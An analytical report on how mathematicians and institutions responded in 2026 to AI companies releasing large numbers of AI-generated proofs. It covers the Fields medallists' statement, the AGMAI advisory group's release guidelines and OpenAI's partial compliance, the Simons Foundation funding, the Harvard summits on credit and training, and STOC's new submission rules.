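Kasirzadeh, a philosopher and mathematician at Carnegie Mellon University and the DeepMind Institute, develops the last argument by comparing two models of progress. In the checklist model, mathematics advances mainly through proofs of the statements on a list of major problems that people drew up fairly recently. In what she calls the generative encounter model, mathematics is open-ended, and its direction depends, at least for now, on people's purposes, desires and experience. OpenAI's release was an enormous advance by the first model, but by the second it was an advance only to the extent that people do something with it.

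No improvement in AI can refute Kasirzadeh's argument, but it is less useful to mathematicians than it looks. If progress means progress for people, then people are necessary by definition, but they don't have to be professors. A society could decide that it wanted mathematics only for engineering and leave the rest to machines, and it would still be following human purposes. Even if Kasirzadeh is right that the choice belongs to people, they may not choose to keep paying for research.

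Mathematicians would also still face the practical choice of which results to study. A specialist may already need far longer to read a manuscript than the model needed to produce it. As proofs become easier to produce, it matters less which problems a company gives its model and more which answers people study. A better model could recommend what to read, but each mathematician would still have limited time to read it.

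People may also decide to keep some problems for themselves even though AI could solve them. Lausson (2026) reported in *Pour le salut de la discipline* that Terence Tao had proposed declaring certain classes of problems off limits to AI. Tao made the proposal in the weeks before the October release to protect the environment in which future mathematicians learn their trade. The proposal answers Wilton and Bradford directly and doesn't depend on any weakness in AI.

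Such a rule would be hard to enforce, since anyone with a subscription to a strong enough model could solve a reserved problem and post the answer. Students could instead practise on problems that AI has already solved, much as chess players train even though computers beat them. They would learn from this but get no credit for a discovery, and under the present system they need that credit to find a job.

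Tao has since suggested changing how mathematicians earn credit. Lausson (2026) recounts in *« Les mathématiques sont infinies »* that Tao called for a "maths 2.0" at Harvard in mid-November. Mathematicians would judge one another by what they can do at a blackboard instead of by how many problems they have solved. A student could then show ability by explaining a theorem that AI had proved. Peyré would like sociologists of science to join such discussions, because they have long studied how a research community chooses its questions and passes on its knowledge.

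## Rules and bodies that mathematicians have set up

Mathematicians began writing rules about AI before OpenAI's October release. In June 2026, after consulting the profession, a working group published the *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics*, a call for action that the International Mathematical Union endorsed. After OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes solution on 8 September, some of the best-known mathematicians decided they had no time for another consultation.

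### The medallists' statement and the Caltech letter

On 11 September, 25 Fields medallists published a statement, which Tao (2026) posted as *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. Duminil-Copin and Villani also signed it. The medallists use "misalignment" to mean a conflict between AI companies, which treat famous problems as a benchmark for their models, and mathematicians, who value a solution mainly for its ideas. In AI research, the word usually means that a system pursues goals its makers did not intend.

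In the past, solving a famous problem was a sure sign of new insight. Other mathematicians then discussed and simplified the argument, ideally until students could learn it from a textbook. If a model supplies the solution and nobody discusses or simplifies it, it no longer brings the understanding that made such solutions valuable. The medallists warn that mass-producing "true/false" answers "could destroy fertile ground". They also object that hurried announcements leave no time to cite the people whose ideas a proof uses.

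Questions of credit had just caused a bitter dispute over the Navier–Stokes problem. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge had worked on the problem in August, using OpenAI's programming assistant, Codex, to tidy up their mathematics. 澎湃新闻's *25位菲尔兹奖得主联名愤怒，OpenAI退出赞助* reports that Buckmaster suspected OpenAI's system had benefited from this material, though he conceded he had no proof. OpenAI replied that his Codex prompts could not have influenced the system in any way. Outsiders cannot settle this without the company's records. Buckmaster gave most of the intellectual credit to Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, two Spanish mathematicians whom OpenAI's announcement did not mention.

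More than 7,000 people signed the medallists' statement within a week, according to Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (2026). In one of the responses, Timothy Nguyen of Google DeepMind writes that the medallists' objections "will not age well". He argues that standards of proof and understanding have always changed, and that no individual can fully absorb the human-written classification of finite simple groups either. He adds that interpreting an AI proof may take a group of mathematicians, as it does with some human proofs. The comparison with the classification is imperfect, because each part of it had an author who understood it when it appeared.

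The medallists ask mathematicians, companies and society to address these issues urgently, but they propose no specific rules. Mathematicians at Caltech wrote an open letter against the Mathathon, an event on their campus that OpenAI was sponsoring. They complained that companies announce that a model has solved a problem, then leave mathematicians to verify, repair or refute the result without pay or credit. OpenAI withdrew its sponsorship after the letter appeared. Mathematicians cannot stop a company from running its own model, but they have some influence over sponsored events because these need a host's cooperation.

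### The founding of AGMAI

OpenAI responded to the medallists' statement by approaching several mathematicians about an external advisory board. They chose to set up an independent group instead, OpenAI agreed, and they invited others to join. AGMAI's *Announcing the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) introduced the group on 21 September. Its nine members are:

- François Charles of the École Normale Supérieure in Paris
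- Camillo De Lellis and Edward Witten of the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, which hosts the group
- Timothy Gowers of the Collège de France and Cambridge
- Martin Hairer of EPFL in Lausanne and Imperial College London
- Nikhil Srivastava of Berkeley
- Ulrike Tillmann of Oxford
- Ravi Vakil of Stanford
- Melanie Matchett Wood of Harvard

Hairer had signed the medallists' statement, while Gowers, also a Fields medallist, had published his reasons for not signing.

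OpenAI disclosed the same day, in its post *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence*, that a model it had begun training on 28 August had already resolved more than 100 long-standing open problems. AGMAI's first task was therefore to advise on how to release these results, and it had no say in whether the model should have attempted the problems.

Hairer (2026), in *Why I agreed to join AGMAI*, describes how the group works. Members are unpaid, and nobody else takes part in their conversations. The Institute for Advanced Study helps with computing, legal questions and communications. The members have signed nothing that limits what they say in public or whom they consult, apart from confidentiality requirements. They are willing to advise any AI company whose models are likely to affect mathematics. AGMAI's *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence* states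 that they have no decision-making power at those companies.

Hairer acknowledges that nine people cannot represent the whole profession, that companies can ignore their advice, and that it would be naive to think companies won't present it in whatever way suits them. He joined partly because mathematicians could hardly complain about careless releases if they refused to explain how to do better.

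A reader, Jerome Buzzi, commented that AI companies could easily have hired academics to help them meet academic standards if they had been interested. OpenAI does employ mathematicians, so it presumably knew the standards. Advice from employees usually stays inside a company, but AGMAI promised to publish its recommendations, so anyone could compare them with what the company does.

### The survey behind the advice

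AGMAI used an online form to ask mathematicians for their views on OpenAI's decision to announce many results without giving details, and received more than 600 replies in about a week. *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics*, which AGMAI published on 29 September 2026, reports that "a clear plurality" of respondents supported the group's recommendations. A plurality can be less than half. Respondents chose to take part, so their answers may differ from those of mathematicians who did not reply.

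The group begins by asking companies to stop testing advanced mathematical problems on proprietary models that other scientists cannot use. It says it does not endorse the practice, but offers further advice because some companies do it anyway. That advice follows three principles. Companies should release significant results responsibly and as soon as possible. If nobody understands a result yet, the company must help people understand it, including with money. Mathematicians should decide for themselves how to do this work.

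AGMAI's recommendations depend on whether anyone understands the proof. A mathematician who fully understands a paper should post it, submit it to a journal and give talks about it, as mathematicians have always done. The paper on minimum spanning trees by Khanna, Putterman and Song fits this category, even though AI supplied its main ideas. Most of the advice concerns proofs that nobody understands yet, which include most of the October manuscripts.

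AGMAI also comments on access to powerful models. Alonso (2026), in *Reseña de «Responsible release of AI-generated mathematics»*, summarises this part as a call for fair access, so that science does not split between people with the best models and people without them. Capucci (2026) welcomed the remark that companies would help mathematics more by giving all mathematicians access to powerful models.

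### What OpenAI did a week later

OpenAI wrote on 6 October that it had drawn on AGMAI's advice. The table compares the recommendations with what the company had done by mid-October.

| AGMAI's recommendation | What OpenAI did | Followed? |
|---|---|---|
| Stop testing advanced problems on proprietary models. | It defended the practice and continued. | No |
| Search the literature and cite related ideas, even if the model found them independently. | It promised better citations in future releases. | Partly, at best |
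| Write each proof as a conventional, readable paper. | It published the proofs as papers, but Moshkovitz found them not especially readable. | Partly |
| Use a scholarly repository that no AI company controls, with permanent identifiers and a record of changes. | It used its own GitHub repository, which has a public record of changes. | Mostly not |
| For each result, publish the model's name, the prompts, a summary of its reasoning, the time taken and the cost. | It published prompts and summaries for ten results and an average amount of computing. It did not name the model. | Mostly not |
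| Formalize proofs as far as possible and state which ones remain unformalized. | It provided Lean proofs of the main theorem for roughly a third of the manuscripts. | Partly |
| Explain how the problems were chosen and how many comparable ones the model failed to solve. | It gave the number of attempts, about 4,000, but apparently not the method of selection. | Partly |
| Fund work on human understanding through existing nonprofit institutions. | It pledged $5 million to a programme that the Simons Foundation runs. | Yes |
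| Give mathematicians fair access to powerful models. | It said it was working to release the model responsibly. | Not yet |

OpenAI defended further testing by saying it needs to evaluate its internal models on mathematics and other sciences to develop better tools for scientists. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reports this reply alongside AGMAI's request. OpenAI does not explain in the reply why the testing must include hundreds of famous open problems before anyone else can use the model. A company has good reason to learn what a model can do before releasing it, including whether it could cause harm, but it could learn a lot from problems with known solutions and a small sample of open ones.

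The choice of repository affects how much readers can rely on the record. OpenAI controls the pages where it withdrew three manuscripts and revised 14, and could later change or remove those pages. With an independent repository, readers would not have to trust the company to preserve what it first published. OpenAI indirectly acknowledged the problem when it wrote that it was still exploring community-hosted alternatives that would meet AGMAI's guidelines.

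AGMAI asked for readable papers because even willing readers had been unable to follow earlier AI proofs. Justin Solomon, a professor at MIT, said on a podcast that he could not get past the first few pages of OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof, according to 新智元's *1500万美元！OpenAI联手Anthropic，请数学家给AI"验卷"* (2026). AGMAI thinks that companies should use their models to improve first drafts instead of leaving this to mathematicians, and that they must still do the best they can if the models cannot reach the usual standard of attribution and exposition.

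It is difficult to do all this and also publish as soon as possible. OpenAI released its manuscripts seven days after AGMAI's advice, which left little time to improve more than 700 of them. AGMAI allowed companies to delay formalization if they state which proofs still lack it, but did not specify how long they may wait to write better papers. OpenAI chose to publish quickly and promised better papers next time.

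The clearest sign that the advice had some effect is that OpenAI disclosed the number of attempts in October, after AGMAI asked for this information in September. It had not done so for its August results. OpenAI may have planned to disclose it anyway, but the company said the recommendations had informed the release. It was willing to change how it presented results but rejected the request that would have restricted its research.

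AGMAI does not seem to have published a verdict on the October release, or any further recommendations, by early December. The Association for Human Mathematics, a group that wants mathematics to centre on human understanding, gave its verdict within a day. Its *AHM Statement on OpenAI's October 6 Release of Mathematical Documents* (2026) accuses OpenAI of ignoring AGMAI's central premise, calls the release "a demonstration of power" and urges mathematicians to stop working with the company.

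The association overstates its case slightly, since AGMAI wrote most of its advice for companies that would continue testing. But, much as Hairer had feared, OpenAI's announcement mentions the advice the company used and omits AGMAI's request in the same document to stop testing. AGMAI's only sanction is to say publicly when a company has ignored it. Unless it does, readers must judge for themselves how closely OpenAI followed the advice.

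### The Simons Foundation's $15 million

On 15 October the Simons Foundation (2026), a private funder of science, announced a $15 million effort to help mathematicians deal with the rise of AI. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Pledges $5 Million for Mathematicians Reviewing AI Research* (2026) reports that the foundation, OpenAI and Anthropic would contribute a mix of money and resources. Mathematicians can submit proposals for workshops, conferences and other activities to assess AI-assisted results and develop standards for reviewing them. The two companies will also give researchers the foundation supports access to AI tools and computing.

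EconoTimes found no separate figures for Anthropic and the foundation in the announcements. 新智元 puts Anthropic's share at $5 million, made up of money, computing and access to Claude. If so, the foundation presumably contributes the remaining $5 million. The cash portion of the total remains unclear.

Euronews' *After AI maths backlash, OpenAI pledges $5m to math foundation* (2026) presents the pledge as a response to criticism. The criticism in September may well have contributed, but OpenAI had already promised funding for workshops the day it released the manuscripts in October, before mathematicians could react to them.

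The sum is substantial compared with the cost of the October results. Based on the rough estimate by Leech and colleagues, the computing for all 4,000 cost between $400,000 and $4 million, excluding model training, if failed attempts cost as much as successful ones. Reading the unformalized manuscripts would take 23 work-years and cost $4.6 million, at $200,000 per specialist work-year including overheads. At the slowest estimate, 70 work-years, it would cost $14 million. But workshops and conferences mostly pay for travel and meetings, so mathematicians may still have to read the manuscripts during time their universities pay for.

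The arrangement also means that AI companies are paying people to assess AI companies' work. None of the three partners seems to have answered this objection directly, but the programme's design partly addresses it. The foundation, which has long experience of funding mathematics, oversees the awards. AGMAI had recommended this so that neither the companies nor AGMAI itself would decide which projects receive money.

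Money can hardly influence whether a Lean-checked proof is correct, because the kernel gives the same result whoever pays. It could more easily influence judgments about whether a result is important or original. A mathematician who hopes for another grant may hesitate to call a famous AI result shallow, since the companies can decide not to renew their support. The programme may also draw people away from their own questions and towards the companies' results, even if nobody tells them what to conclude. Having two rival companies involved helps a little, since researchers can use Claude to look for faults in OpenAI's work and OpenAI's models to look for faults in Anthropic's.

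The foundation also runs the Flatiron Institute, where Mallat has a research post. It has helped pay for the development of Lean and supports Quanta Magazine, which describes itself as editorially independent. These connections are not evidence of bias, but they show how few institutions pay for this kind of work.

### The Harvard summits

The other problem the Caltech mathematicians raised is that checking and explaining AI results earns little credit, and workshops do not solve it. Universities decide what counts towards a degree or a job, and two meetings at Harvard dealt with that question.

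Harvard's Center of Mathematical Sciences and Applications (CMSA) brought together 24 mathematicians on 17 and 18 September to discuss doctoral programmes. A panel of graduate students and postdocs also contributed, according to Harvard CMSA's *Summit on PhD Math Education in the Age of AI* (2026). Wood was one of the four organisers and Vakil took part. Both appeared as members of AGMAI a few days later. The participants offered their recommendations as a starting point for discussions in each department.

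A group of researchers in symplectic geometry, a field that grew out of the mathematics of motion, gave students more direct advice in Proofs and Prompts' *Recommendations on the use of AI for PhD students and supervisors* (2026). They accept AI as a tool but insist that mathematicians must decide which questions are important and remain the only judges of whether a result is interesting. They consider it unacceptable to delegate these decisions to any machine, however intelligent, so their rule would still apply if a better model removed Peyré's doubts about AI's judgment. But the rule is only advice, and according to the post's introduction, such guidelines may soon be obsolete.

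The second Harvard summit, on research, took place on 22 and 23 October with 32 participants from universities, government and industry. Harvard CMSA's *Report of Summit on Math Research in the Age of AI* (2026) recommends that mathematicians stop valuing the first proof of a result most highly, particularly when someone can easily get that proof from an AI system. It also recommends that turning a verified AI proof of a significant result into readable mathematics count as an important contribution. Under such a rule, Moshkovitz would earn substantial credit for explaining the Unique Games proof, although OpenAI's model found the proof.

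They also want departments to value independent proofs and partial progress that overlap with an AI result. This would protect a student who had spent three years on a problem that a model then solved in an afternoon. Some of their suggestions are ones that departments could adopt immediately:

- Applicants could submit explanatory videos or statements about how they communicate mathematics.
- Departments could accept research statements that do not mention future plans, since a model might carry out the plans first.
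- Large teams could specify who did the analysis, validation or writing, as laboratory scientists do.
- If a paper does not separate these roles, all its authors should understand it in detail and take responsibility for its claims. Checking by Lean or AI does not replace this responsibility.

The participants also want mathematicians to keep opportunities to contribute without AI tools. This resembles Tao's proposal to reserve some problems for people, but it does not require anyone to stop using AI elsewhere.

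They admit that the new forms of evaluation may mean more work for professors, at least for a while. Judging an explanation takes a committee much longer than counting papers. An explanation is also easy to misjudge, because AI may have written it. A department that rewarded written explanations without questioning their authors would soon have the same problem with explanations that it now has with proofs.

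### STOC and the limit of three papers

STOC, the theoretical computer science conference that asks authors for videos, has gone further than the Harvard participants. Its programme committee, in *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* (2026), argues that AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. The committee adopted these experimental rules for the 2027 edition:

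- Each author may submit at most five papers.
- The submissions are public and carry the authors' names.
- Each paper needs a video in which an author explains the work.
- Authors and reviewers may use AI.

The limit of five discourages people from submitting everything a model produces. Because names are public, authors risk their reputations if a paper turns out to be wrong or trivial. The video is supposed to show that at least one author can explain the result, though someone could read out an AI-written script. Unrehearsed questions would be a better test, but they would take far more of the reviewers' time.

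The two previous editions drew about 800 submissions. In November the conference's public list, *STOC 2027 Submissions*, showed 1,665. The rules did not keep the total near its old level. A limit of five papers per person could hardly have done so, since 333 people writing alone could submit 1,665 papers within it. There might have been even more submissions without the rules. The total also does not show whether authors understand their papers, which was the committee's main concern. Better evidence would be how many papers reviewers reject for poor explanation, and whether accepted papers contain fewer errors than before.

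Hiring committees face a similar flood of papers. Fortnow (2026) reports in *How Will We Judge?* that a group of theoretical computer science faculty proposed that committees consider any of a candidate's works from before July 2026, but at most three from then onwards. Committees should also test how well candidates understand these works. A candidate would then gain nothing from producing 30 papers with AI and might do better to spend the time studying three.

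The proposal puts the youngest candidates at a disadvantage. Someone who received a doctorate in 2024 can present three recent papers and everything they wrote before July 2026, whereas someone who began research this autumn can present only three papers. Committees could correct for this by comparing candidates at the same stage of their careers. Testing candidates' understanding would also help the younger ones, since a person can discuss a theorem well without having a long list of publications.

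### Which rules have any force

STOC can refuse a paper without a video, and a department can refuse to consider a fourth paper. These measures bind people who want a publication or a job. A company that puts its results on GitHub needs neither, so the strictest rules apply to mathematicians, while companies can choose whether to follow AGMAI's advice. The advice on hiring and doctoral training is also voluntary until individual departments adopt it.

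Mathematicians have some influence over companies because companies want their approval and cooperation. OpenAI sought their advice after a public protest and withdrew from the Mathathon after a letter. The Association for Human Mathematics proposed a widespread refusal to work with the company, which would use this influence more fully. But mathematicians disagree about whether refusing is wise, and refusing would cut them off from people who might listen. Eight days after the association's appeal, the Simons Foundation announced its programme with OpenAI and Anthropic.

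AGMAI's advice applies to every AI company, including Anthropic, which announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis on 20 November. The proof fully met the recommendation on formalization, but it came without the conventional paper that AGMAI had asked companies to prepare for every result that nobody yet understood.

Physical Superintelligence came closer to AGMAI's aim with its quantum computing result, which experts had several weeks to study before the announcement. Neither case shows whether the recommendations changed anyone's behaviour, because a company may have its own reasons to be careful or to hurry. The Simons programme could give better evidence by publishing a list of the 372 result families and recording which ones someone outside OpenAI has checked and explained.
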